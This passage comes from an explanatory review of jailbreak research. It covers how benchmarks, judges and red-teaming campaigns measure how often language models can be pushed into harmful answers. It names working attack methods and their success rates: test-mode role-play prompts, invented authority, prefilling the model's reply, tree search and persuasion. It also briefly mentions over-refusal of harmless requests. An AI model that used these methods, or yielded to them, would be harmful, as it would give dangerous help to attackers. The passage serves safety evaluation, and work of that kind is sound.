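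Small details of an attack can greatly change its success rate. For five of the attacks, the researchers compared versions built from each attack's paper alone with versions that also used its original code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, and one attack gained almost 49 percentage points. A benchmark that rebuilds attacks from incomplete descriptions can therefore make models look safer than they are.

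Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks on ten models. The requests came from AdvBench, a commonly used set of harmful instructions, and GPT-4o judged the responses. These three models show how much the results varied.

| Model | Average success rate | Lowest | Highest | Attacks that never succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.8% | 50% | 100% | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 0% | 94% | 6 of 30 |
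| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.13% | 0% | 82% | 15 of 30 |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, has by far the lowest average attack success rate. Two attacks account for almost half of that average, which would be about 5% without them. One makes the model reconstruct a hidden request in several steps and succeeds 82% of the time. The other presents the request as part of a crime report for analysis and succeeds 51% of the time. An attacker who can choose the method will care more about the highest success rate than the average, and GPT-OSS-120B's highest rate is much closer to GPT-5.1's.

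Attacks that turn the request into code, a query or another structured format were the most successful class overall, at 66.0%, but their success differed greatly between models. They succeeded 65.2% of the time on GPT-5.1 and only 2.1% of the time on GPT-OSS-120B. Fang and colleagues suggest that companies train commercial assistants to handle structured requests reliably, which also helps attackers, whereas a research-oriented model is freer to refuse suspicious formats. Testing this would require measuring how often GPT-OSS-120B refuses harmless code and queries, but AdvBench contains only harmful requests. The class also included only three attacks.

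### When the better attack depends on the model

In statistics, an interaction effect occurs when the effect of one variable depends on another. Here, it means that one attack's advantage over another depends on the model.

Fang and colleagues report a striking example. Some attacks use repeated sampling, which means trying many random variants and keeping any that works. Others use feedback, revising the prompt after each of the model's answers. If a success rate depended only on how vulnerable the model was in general and how strong the attack was in general, we would expect

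expected rate = model's average + attack type's average − overall average

GPT-5.1 averages 38.9% over the two attack types, repeated sampling averages 48.0% over the two models, and the overall average is 48.6%. The expected rate for repeated sampling on GPT-5.1 is therefore about 38%. The table compares the measured rates with expected rates calculated this way.

| Model | Sampling, measured | Sampling, expected | Feedback, measured | Feedback, expected |
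|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 50.9% | 38% | 26.8% | 39% |
| GPT-4 | 45.0% | 58% | 71.5% | 59% |

Each measured rate differs from the expected one by nearly 13 points, and that difference is the interaction. Sampling did far better than feedback on GPT-5.1 and far worse on GPT-4, so their averages over both models are almost equal (48.0% for sampling and 49.2% for feedback).

No single ranking of the attacks fits both models, because feedback works better than sampling on GPT-4 but worse on GPT-5.1. No single ranking of the models fits both attacks either, since GPT-5.1 is much safer than GPT-4 against feedback but slightly less safe against sampling. Converting the percentages to another scale wouldn't help, because the order within each row and column would stay the same.

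However, the reversal may not apply to sampling in general, because it depends on one method, JAIL-CON, which gives the model two tasks at once. Two of the five attacks in the sampling group are variants of JAIL-CON, and they succeeded 94% and 90% of the time on GPT-5.1. The other three must have averaged about 23.5%, below the 26.8% for feedback. Fang and colleagues suggest that feedback helps more when a model's refusals reveal something useful to the attacker, but the reversal is weak evidence for this.

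The evidence that a model's vulnerability depends on the individual attack is much stronger. One JAIL-CON variant scored 94% on GPT-5.1, 100% on Qwen3-14B and 0% on GPT-OSS-120B. The multi-step reconstruction attack scored 82% on GPT-OSS-120B. It also belongs to the sampling group, so it can't have scored more than about 71% on GPT-5.1, even though GPT-5.1 has a much higher average attack success rate.

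Fang and colleagues ran each attack with the settings from its own paper rather than giving every attack the same number of attempts. Two of the feedback attacks, PAIR and GTA, used far more text per request than some equally successful attacks. A comparison between sampling and feedback attacks is therefore partly a comparison of how many attempts and how much text they used.

### The Resilience Gap

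MLCommons, an association that develops shared industry benchmarks, measures how often harmful requests succeed both with and without an attack, whereas Jailbreak Foundry measures only how often they succeed with one. In 2026, Maple and colleagues published the results of the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, which tested eight open-weight models. They sent each model 264 harmful requests in plain form and then again disguised using twelve attacks, and analysed the results for eleven of the attacks.

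Their main measure is the Resilience Gap, which Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, introduced with a draft version of the benchmark:

Resilience Gap = share of safe responses without an attack − share of safe responses under attack

The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% under attack, an increase of 7.57 percentage points.

Readers need the starting rate to interpret the gap. A model that goes from 1% unsafe responses to 9% has the same gap as one that goes from 40% to 48%. A model that already answers every harmful request has a gap of zero, because its rate cannot rise.

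The starting rate also depends on how the researchers chose the requests. They had 12 models answer about 12,000 prompts, kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two models, and favoured prompts that most models had handled safely. From these, reviewers picked 24 short, clear prompts for each of eleven hazards. The requests are therefore near the boundary of what models refuse, so 11.08% isn't an estimate of how often models answer harmful requests in general.

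The results for four of the hazards show what attacks changed.

| Hazard | Unsafe without an attack | Unsafe under attack | Resilience Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 points |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 points |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 points |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 points |

Models were best at refusing plain requests about violence and weapons, but they lost most of this advantage under attack. However, the low starting rates are based on very few cases. Eight models each received 24 plain requests per hazard, so the 1.56% rate for violent crimes represents three of 192 responses.

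Smaller models lost much more safety under attack than larger ones. The average gap was about 21 points for the three models in the benchmark's smaller size class (up to 31 billion parameters). The average over all eight models was 7.57, so the five larger models must have averaged roughly zero. The draft version found an average gap of 19.8 points, and MLCommons reported that all 39 models it tested did worse under attack than on plain requests. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the lower figure in v1.0 as progress, because the two versions used different models, requests, attacks and judges.

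Role-play and templates produced unsafe responses most often, at 35.7%, followed by structured wrappers at 32.8%. Encoding, direct instructions to ignore the rules, and two kinds of small changes to the text all had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%, barely above the rate for plain requests. The rate for encoding may be low partly because models couldn't read the encoded text. Jailbreak Foundry also found that structured formats and contextual wrappers, which include role-play, worked best on average. Because the two benchmarks used mostly different models and different judges, their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

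The benchmark provides little evidence about misdirection. Its twelfth attack was the only one from the "Content Framing & Deception" category, and the researchers dropped it from the analysis because their judge couldn't assess it properly.

Outside readers also cannot look for interaction effects in the published results, because Maple and colleagues give an average for each attack category and an overall result for each model but withhold the results for each pairing. We could use the averages to calculate expected rates like the ones for GPT-4 and GPT-5.1, but we would need the measured rate for each pairing to see how it differs from the expected one. The researchers withhold these results partly because the details could help attackers, and partly because the researchers cannot yet give reliable margins of error.

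### Three models that looked safer under attack

Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative Resilience Gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses to disguised requests than to plain ones. Maple and colleagues list several possible reasons but say they can't tell from their results which is correct.

The models may have failed to understand some disguised requests, as weak models do with ciphers, and given useless replies that counted as safe. This probably isn't the main reason, because we would then expect smaller gaps for the smaller models, which are generally worse at decoding, and their gaps were larger.

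The judge may have missed harmful answers. An attack often makes the model answer in an unusual form, and a judge that can't interpret that form may rate a harmful answer as safe. The opposite error could also produce a negative gap. If the judge wrongly flags careful answers to plain requests but recognises flat refusals as safe, a model that switches from careful answers to refusals when attacked will seem to improve. The choice of requests could make this worse, because the researchers used the benchmark's evaluator to find prompts that had drawn unsafe responses. This would favour prompts whose harmless answers the evaluator tends to flag.

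Finally, the models may have recognised the jailbreak itself. A model that is robust in the ordinary sense sees through the disguise and treats the request as it would a plain one, which brings the gap to zero. The gap is truly negative only if the disguise makes the model more cautious than the plain request does. That caution could be sensible, since people seldom disguise innocent questions. But it could also be excessive, as with the version of GPT-3.5 that refused to add 1 and 1 inside a familiar jailbreak prompt. If a publisher trained the detective-novel assistant to refuse every message written as a scene with an inspector, its gap would improve, but it would also refuse readers' requests for harmless stories.

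Researchers could separate these explanations by putting harmless questions in the same disguises. A model that answers them correctly can read the disguise, and one that refuses them is reacting to the disguise's form. People would also have to check a sample of the judge's decisions on each model. Maple and colleagues say future work may separate refusals caused by the jailbreak's form from those caused by the harmful request.

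### What the judge's errors allow us to conclude

Maple and colleagues compared their judge with human labels and found that it marked 16.4% of unsafe responses as safe and 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe. They had tuned it to miss few unsafe responses, which tends to produce more false alarms.

These error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. If they did, the measured rate would be

measured rate = 83.6% × true rate + 37.9% × (1 − true rate)

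The equation predicts a measured rate of at least 37.9% whatever the true rate is, because even a perfectly safe set of responses would produce that many false alarms. The benchmark measured 18.65%, so solving the equation for the true rate gives −42%, which is impossible.

Maple and colleagues explicitly define the 37.9% as the share of safe responses that the judge flagged, not the share of flagged responses that were really safe. The rate must therefore have been much lower in the benchmark than in the set used to measure it. If the judge flags unsafe responses more often than safe ones, it flagged at most 18.65% of the safe responses under attack and at most 11.08% of the safe responses to plain requests.

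The most likely reason is that the two sets contained different mixtures of responses. The human labels cover 859 responses to attacks based on just 15 requests. A judge's false-alarm rate depends on the kinds of safe responses in the set. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of plain refusals and 40% of strange but harmless answers. If 80% of the safe responses are plain refusals, it flags 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 40% = 8.8% of the safe responses. If only 5% are plain refusals, it flags 38%.

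This matters for the Resilience Gap, because an attack changes the mixture. If the judge's error rates were the same with and without attacks, its mistakes would make the gap look too small:

true gap = measured gap ÷ (share of unsafe responses caught − share of safe responses flagged)

If the judge catches 83.6% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, the true gap is 7.57 ÷ 0.736, or about 10 points. But if the judge makes more false alarms under attack, it could report a gap where none exists. For example, suppose that 5% of responses were unsafe in both conditions and the judge caught 83.6% of them. False-alarm rates of 7.3% on plain requests and 15.2% under attack would then produce the published figures. Maple and colleagues say that responses to attacks are harder to judge, so some increase in false alarms is likely. This makes the 7.57-point figure imprecise, but it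 probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since studies with human labels have also found that jailbreaks work.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides further evidence that automatic judges do badly on hard cases. Researchers ran five attacks, including plain requests sent repeatedly, on four open-weight models and collected the answers. People labelled 6,642 answers that one judge had flagged as harmful. They rated 1,437 as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, although the paper swaps the two percentages.

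The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers for each pairing of attack and model. Most did little better than guessing. On answers to plain requests, a widely used judge from the HarmBench benchmark was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Combining judges didn't solve the problem, because they sometimes gave the same wrong verdict.

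Like the 37.9%, these figures don't apply to ordinary benchmark runs, because people labelled only answers that had been convincing enough to get flagged. That left out the obvious refusals that judges handle well. But the results show that a judge's errors can depend on the pairing of attack and model, so some of the apparent interaction between the two in a grid of success rates could come from the judge. Jailbreak Foundry used GPT-4o to judge all ten models, including GPT-4o itself, and Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that models favour their own output.

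Attacks that make many attempts benefit most from a judge's false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 harmless answers is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39%. In one comparison from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success rate tried up to 10,000 random variations per request. It fell to last place once the researchers corrected for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

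A benchmark can also correct its results by rearranging the formula for the measured rate:

true rate = (measured rate − share of safe responses flagged) ÷ (share of unsafe responses caught − share of safe responses flagged)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction of this kind, with margins of error that account for uncertainty from both the test and the human-labelled sample. The correction works only if the sample resembles the test, and a mismatch between them produced the impossible −42%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that researchers need to justify using one set of error rates for several models, and that even a small remaining bias can put two closely matched models in the wrong order.

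For MLCommons, that would mean labelling many more responses from each model. So far, nine people have labelled the same 40 responses, and one person has labelled the rest. The nine showed good agreement on whether each response was unsafe (0.88, where 1 is perfect). Maple and colleagues argue that their judge is still good enough to sort models into broad grades because errors common to all models partly cancel out, but they acknowledge that errors that differ between models do not cancel out.

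### One setting or a whole family of attacks

Many attacks have settings, such as the wording of a template, the number of rounds or the difficulty of a cipher. Benchmarks usually test one combination. Jailbreak Foundry used the settings from each attack's paper, and MLCommons chose the settings that worked best on three models in preliminary tests.

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that this understates what an attacker can do. They propose two measures to report alongside the success rate:

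Variant Sensitivity Measure = (best success rate − mean success rate) ÷ best success rate

Union Coverage = share of requests on which at least one setting succeeds

The Variant Sensitivity Measure is 0 if all settings work equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. Union Coverage measures how many requests succeed when an attacker tries every setting.

They tested PAIR, in which one language model revises a prompt based on another model's answers, with three templates and up to three rounds. On the small model Mistral 7B, the best combination of template and number of rounds succeeded on 69% of 100 requests, but the mean over all nine combinations was 39.7%. The Variant Sensitivity Measure is therefore (69 − 39.7) ÷ 69, or 0.425. With three rounds, at least one of the templates succeeded on 88% of the requests, 19 percentage points more than the best template alone.

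Maple, Kumar and Tapwal conclude that different templates break different requests, but repeated attempts could explain much of this. After one round, the three templates succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests, and at least one of them succeeded on 48%. Three independent attempts with those success rates would be expected to succeed at least once on 1 − (0.81 × 0.83 × 0.76), or 49%, of requests. To show that the variety of templates matters, the researchers would have to compare the three templates with three runs of the same template. Union Coverage also accumulates the judge's false alarms, as does any measure that counts a request as broken if any one of many attempts succeeds.

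Their other example is a cipher attack that teaches the model a new alphabet. On Mistral 7B, the best of 36 settings succeeded on 81% of requests, the mean was 16%, and Union Coverage was 100%. But the best setting leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so it isn't a cipher. Among the settings that did change letters, the best succeeded on only 28% of requests. The example shows that a single figure can mislead, though not quite in the way intended, because a reader who saw only the 81% would wrongly attribute that success to the cipher.

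A defender still has reason to want both measures, because an attacker who can try every setting benefits from the extra attempts, whatever the reason they help. The argument also weakens conclusions drawn from a single benchmark result. An attack that scores 0% on GPT-OSS-120B with the attack's published settings might succeed with other settings, so the result shows only that the published version failed.

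### Old attacks and missing safeguards

Published attacks become less useful as tests because developers can train models to resist them. Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the success rates in the original papers, and they note that some of the attacks are several years old and newer models may be less susceptible. Their benchmark therefore keeps its attacks secret, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but also harder for other researchers to check the results. Jailbreak Foundry tries to stay current by adding new attacks quickly. However, the newest of its ten models, GPT-5.1, dates from 2025, and an average over ten mostly older models is a poor guide to what attackers face today.

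Both benchmarks tested models without the safety classifiers that companies often place around them. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, found that at least one filter could detect nearly every attack they tried, so a complete product may be less vulnerable than success rates for the model alone suggest. Maple and colleagues likewise expect systems with such safeguards to do better than models without them.

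Each MLCommons attack is also a single message, and single-message results can be a poor guide to results in longer conversations. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, compared the two on a range of models. The difference in success rates ranged from −35 percentage points for Amazon's Nova Lite to +55 points for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The effect of conversation length therefore depends on the model, which is another interaction effect like the one for attack type.

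A fixed set of attacks can't show how much harder a determined attacker would have to work to succeed. The research organisation FAR.AI tries to measure this directly. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks the safeguards of four leading models by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak them reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

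## Red-teaming of released systems by experts and by automated attackers

A red-teamer can try something else when an attack fails, whereas a benchmark runs the same attacks regardless. Researchers can therefore measure a system's defences by how much effort it takes to beat them. When they attack a released product through the company's own interface, the result also reflects any safety classifiers the company runs there, which most benchmarks leave out.

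### The time and cost of finding a jailbreak

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given after the release of GPT-5, Xander Davies reported how much working time it took to jailbreak different models. Davies's team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, looks for universal jailbreaks. The team needed about ten minutes to break one model with an attack that was already public, and more than seven hours to break a model released six months later. By the time of the talk, the team had jailbroken every model it had tested.

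The team needed from half an hour to five hours for the latest models from different companies. The times also differed within a single model, where the team needed about five hours for a narrow category of biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A company's report of strong safeguards and a user's screenshot of a toxic answer can both be accurate, because they may concern different kinds of request.

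Davies calls time a rough measure. It depends on the attackers' skill and luck, and the ten minutes don't include the time spent inventing the public attack. But the team probably had six more months of experience when it attacked the later model, which would make the improvement look smaller than it was.

FAR.AI measures effort in dollars, with a repeatable procedure. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) broke known jailbreaks into 67 components, such as role-play framings, claims of authority, encodings and follow-up messages. Software randomly combined these into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer specified another 500 by hand. The researchers tried the attacks on 360 harmful requests in five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber), dropping unpromising attacks early to save money. They called an attack universal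 if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is a lower bound. Even if 1,000 random attacks all fail, as many as 0.3% of such attacks might still work, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance that all 1,000 would fail (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). An attacker who kept searching might eventually find one that works, or there might be none.

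Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. But the random and expert attacks did best in much the same combinations of model and domain, and their average success rates across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains had a rank correlation of 0.93. The expert had mostly found better ways to exploit weaknesses that random search also exposed, so a developer could find those weaknesses cheaply without hiring an expert. Some components raised success rates on both models and in every domain, while others helped only in certain combinations.

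The counts of universal jailbreaks are probably too low. When Timm and colleagues compared their automatic judge with human labels on 600 responses, it missed 23.6% of the successful attacks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures. With those error rates, an attack would need a true success rate of

(75% − 2.3%) ÷ (76.4% − 2.3%) = 98%

to reach the 75% threshold. In biology, where the judge missed 33% of successes, even an attack that always worked would normally fall short. Yet an earlier model, Grok 4.3, had ten universal jailbreaks in biology, so the judge must miss fewer of the answers that the strongest attacks produce. Its errors are unlikely to explain the zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI, since earlier models from both companies had rarely given way even in preliminary tests.

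All 1,500 attacks were static. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods because of their cost, although they expect these to be particularly effective against the most robust models. Their result for Fable 5 therefore can't show how the model would fare against an attacker who reads its refusals and tries again.

### An automated attacker against three Claude models

Software can attempt jailbreaks far more often than people can. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) states that automated attacks with access to a model's internals find strange but highly effective inputs that human red-teamers often miss. An outsider attacking a closed model lacks this access but can use another language model to write and revise the prompts.

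In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Nicola Franco (2026) of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence used open-weight models to attack three Anthropic models: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1. The attacking models had no refusals, so they would write whatever the attack required. The test set contained 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from privacy to child safety.

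Franco used four families of attack, all of which a reader could also try on the detective-novel assistant to get the murderer's name. The first is a fixed trick, such as shifting the letters of the question. The second is a single message that gives a persuasive reason for wanting the name. The third and fourth are adaptive attacks. In the third, the reader rewrites that message after each refusal. In the fourth, called tree search, the reader writes several versions, drops the weakest and develops the others further.

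During each attack, a fast judge model flagged possible successes. Five judge models from different companies then reviewed each flagged answer, and Franco counted a success only if at least four of them rated it harmful.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six fixed transformations | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive message | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated refinement | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not tested |
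| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The refinement figures cover different parts of the test set, so they can't be used to compare models fairly. For tree search, the gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 (667 successes against 685) is small enough to be due to chance.

The fixed transformations included Base64, other ciphers, split text, a DAN-style role-play prompt and a request for an encyclopaedia article. They hardly ever worked. Even if the role-play prompt had produced all 80 successes on Opus 4.8, it would have worked on only 1.0% of the requests. On Fable 5, where there were 17 successes, it could have worked on at most 0.2%.

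Just over half of the successful tree searches against the two Fable models needed only the first of three steps. Each step tries several prompts, so these searches did not necessarily succeed on the first prompt.

The models were also weakest on different subjects. Across tree search and persuasion attacks combined, Opus 4.8 was weakest on technical crime, where attacks succeeded 26.7% of the time for phishing and ransomware and 21.9% for software exploits. The rates for both Fable models were close to zero on these subjects. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation (45.6%) and white-collar crime (31.7%), and Fable 5 on misinformation (21.7%). An average over all subjects is therefore a poor guide for a company that needs protection in only one.

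A new version of a model may resist some attacks better than the old one and others worse. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the success rate of tree search on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, but the success rate of persuasion on criminal and economic requests rose from 0.5% to 15.7%. Franco advises companies to repeat such tests for every version.

Some of these successes may not be due to the attack. Franco gives no success rate for plain requests, and the ten categories include medical, legal and financial advice, much of which a model may properly give. An answer counted as a success only if the judges found it harmful, which removes some of these cases, but a plain-request baseline would show how many remain.

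Franco's results for Opus 4.8 are compatible with FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreak for that model, because a model can have many narrow weaknesses without a universal one that a static search can find. Franco's attacker wrote new prompts for each request, so a success shows only that some prompt worked on that request. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI looked for a single technique that an attacker could reuse across most of a domain.

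### Resistance to persuasion and resistance to search

Franco concludes that these models differ more in their resistance to persuasion than in their resistance to tree search. Persuasion succeeded 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, while tree search succeeded only 1.7 times as often.

Fable 5 also returned nothing to many prompts, and an empty response can't count as harmful, so Franco recalculated the rates using only the attempts that got a text response. The published response rates, which pool both kinds of attack, are 91.0% for Opus 4.8, 56.1% for Fable 5 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Dividing the original rates by these doesn't reproduce the recalculated ones. For example, for tree search on Fable 5, 5.02% ÷ 56.1% is 8.9%, but Franco reports 9.7%.

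This is because Franco divided the successes for each attack by the number of responses to that attack alone. The 393 successful tree searches against Fable 5 are 9.74% of about 4,035 responses, so 52% of the 7,826 attempts drew a response. The same calculation gives the other response rates in this table, and the two rates for each model average to the published figure.

| Model | Tree search: drew a response | Tree search: success among these | Persuasion: drew a response | Persuasion: success among these |
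|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 84% | 10.1% | 98% | 3.1% |
| Fable 5 | 52% | 9.7% | 61% | 0.7% |
| Fable 5.1 | 73% | 12.1% | 80% | 9.5% |

Among attempts that got a response, tree search worked about equally well on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Franco infers that Fable 5 had seemed more resistant to search mostly because it responded less often. Persuasion's success rate still differed across all three models.

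A "response" here is any text, including a written refusal, so the adjusted rates don't measure how often a model gives harmful help once it has agreed to answer. The rates are also hard to compare because the three models responded to different sets of prompts. If Fable 5 returned nothing for the most blatant prompts, its remaining prompts would be subtler than those for Opus 4.8.

An empty response may also come from a safety classifier, since a model that refuses usually writes a sentence or two. Anthropic gave Fable 5's classifiers a wider safety margin than those of earlier models, which would make empty responses more common. If classifiers produced the empty responses, the adjustment leaves part of Fable 5's defences out of the measurement. The adjusted figure would help a researcher studying the underlying model, but the unadjusted 5.02% is the relevant figure for an attacker, who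 has to get past the classifier too.

Franco's conclusion depends only partly on the adjustment. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 faced the same attacking model, and persuasion succeeded seven times as often on Opus 4.8 as on Fable 5, while tree search succeeded 1.7 times as often. In percentage points, though, the unadjusted gap is larger for tree search (3.5 points) than for persuasion (2.6). Persuasion separates the two models more on both scales only after the adjustment.

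The comparison with Fable 5.1 has a further weakness. Franco used a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters to attack Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but some months later used a newer Qwen3.8 model with 27 billion to attack Fable 5.1. If the newer model writes better prompts, Fable 5.1 will look more vulnerable than it is. Franco replies that a stronger attacker should have raised the success of both attacks about equally, and should not have made child-safety requests less successful.

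The second of these arguments is stronger than the first. In a tree search, an attacker can recover from a poor opening prompt by revising it, whereas one-shot persuasion depends entirely on that prompt. An attacking model that writes better could therefore improve persuasion more than search. Franco also changed the judge that guided the tree search. Against Fable 5.1, the attacking model judged its own progress, and the panel later confirmed 93.8% of the answers it flagged, compared with 59.9% in the tree search against Fable 5. A judge that flags only clear cases probably misses more borderline ones, which would lower Fable 5.1's score for tree search. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would show how much of the difference comes from the target models, but Franco has not done this.

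The panel rule also matters. This table shows the success rate for tree search and persuasion combined, depending on how many of the five judges had to agree.

| Judges who had to agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least three | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least four | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All five | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

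Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule, but Opus 4.8 looks slightly worse than Fable 5.1 under the most lenient rule and three times as safe under the strictest. Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20% of the flagged answers, while the other four judges confirmed 58% to 67%, so the four-vote rule usually required all four of them to agree.

Nobody has checked the panel's verdicts against human labels on a large scale. Franco read a random sample of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 and found that about a fifth of the model's answers began with a refusal or a warning. In one, the model condemned emotional abuse and then listed manipulation tactics as things to recognise. A judge that read only the opening would count such an answer as safe.

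### Open-weight models that refuse plain requests

The Claude models resisted most adaptive attacks. Some open-weight models that refuse almost every plain request have failed against much simpler ones.

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro through its maker's interface. The model refused all plain requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. Three attacks then succeeded on 98% to 100% of the requests in every domain.

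| Attack | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Public prompt that simulates a developer's test mode | 15 minutes | 100% |
| Invented user with special authority | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Supplying the start of the model's reply | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

Someone had shared the first prompt on social media as an attack on an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the new model. The jailbreaks also barely reduced the model's abilities in biology, chemistry and coding, so poor answers did not protect against misuse either.

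Other tests had made the same model look much safer. The cloud company Ubicloud gave it 93.5 out of 100 for resisting two kinds of published attack, and in the MLCommons benchmark it gave fewer unsafe responses when attacked than when not. The choice of attacks probably explains most of the conflict. FAR.AI reported three attacks that worked, whereas a benchmark score is an average over attacks chosen in advance. If one of eleven attacks always succeeds and the others always fail, the average success rate is only about 9%.

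Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found a similar contrast in Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, they report that it complied with 0.3% of plain harmful requests, but gave harmful help on up to 99.4% when the attacker wrote the opening of its reply, using the same short text each time. Kwon's experiments on a small Qwen model suggest that this works because ordinary text prediction favours continuing a reply that has begun in an agreeable way.

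A company that runs its own model can stop users from writing any part of the reply. But once it has published the weights, it can't enforce this rule on people who run the model themselves or fix the copies they have already downloaded. Davies also saw much less progress on safeguards where attackers can manipulate a model's weights.

Moonshot also tried a different kind of safeguard. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking data before it released the weights. The aim was to leave the model with less harmful knowledge to reveal, whether or not it refuses. To test whether this worked, researchers would have to measure how well the jailbroken model performs on hacking tasks. A high compliance rate doesn't show that the removal failed, because a model may comply and still give poor instructions.

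A joint evaluation by the UK institute and its US counterpart, published by the standards agency NIST, separately assessed the abilities and safeguards of an earlier model, Kimi K3. It found that K3 was significantly worse at cyberattacks than the leading models, but that its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop software exploits. For now, a model's limited ability may restrict the harm that weak safeguards allow, but this protection shrinks with each more capable release.

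### Why fixed role-play fails here and works elsewhere

Old jailbreaks have become less effective on successive Claude models. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme, keeps a catalogue of known jailbreaks and tries them on each new release. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 of them worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5.

The trend is consistent with Franco's finding that Fable 5 is more robust than Opus 4.8, but the size of the drop is uncertain. Hall doesn't give the number of jailbreaks in the catalogue, so we can't turn the counts into success rates. 0DIN ran out of time to test Fable 5, because Anthropic withdrew the model three days after its release. A catalogue of known attacks also favours newer models, whose developers have had more time to train against them. The count of 11 is a minimum that leaves out any attacks people might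 invent for Fable 5.

Fixed role-play succeeded far more often in the benchmarks than in Franco's tests. In the MLCommons benchmark, role-play and templates drew unsafe responses from open-weight models 35.7% of the time, while Franco's six fixed transformations together succeeded 0.17% of the time on Opus 4.8. Differences in the models, the age of the attacks and the judges could each contribute to this gap.

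Differences in judging can explain only a small part of the gap. In the campaigns for which Franco gives figures, the panel confirmed between 15.5% and 93.8% of the flagged answers. If it also confirmed only 15.5% for the fixed transformations, counting every flagged answer would have raised the rate on Opus 4.8 from 0.17% to about 1.1%. The MLCommons judge raised many false alarms, but people who labelled answers by hand have also found role-play effective against weaker models. MLCommons also used borderline requests, but in plain form these drew unsafe responses only 11.08% of the time, so they can't explain a rate of 35.7%.

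The age of the attack matters more. DAN has been public for more than three years, and developers can train a model to recognise its wording. Timm and colleagues therefore expected exact copies of public prompts to work poorly, and rewrote them while keeping the mechanism. In Franco's tests, the attacking model wrote new persuasive messages, which included role-play and imagined situations, and these succeeded on 7.63% of requests to Fable 5.1. Franco didn't test the fixed transformations on that model and doesn't separate role-play from other kinds of persuasion. Still, on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, new persuasive messages worked at least ten times as often as the fixed transformations, so resistance to DAN is poor evidence of resistance to role-play in general.

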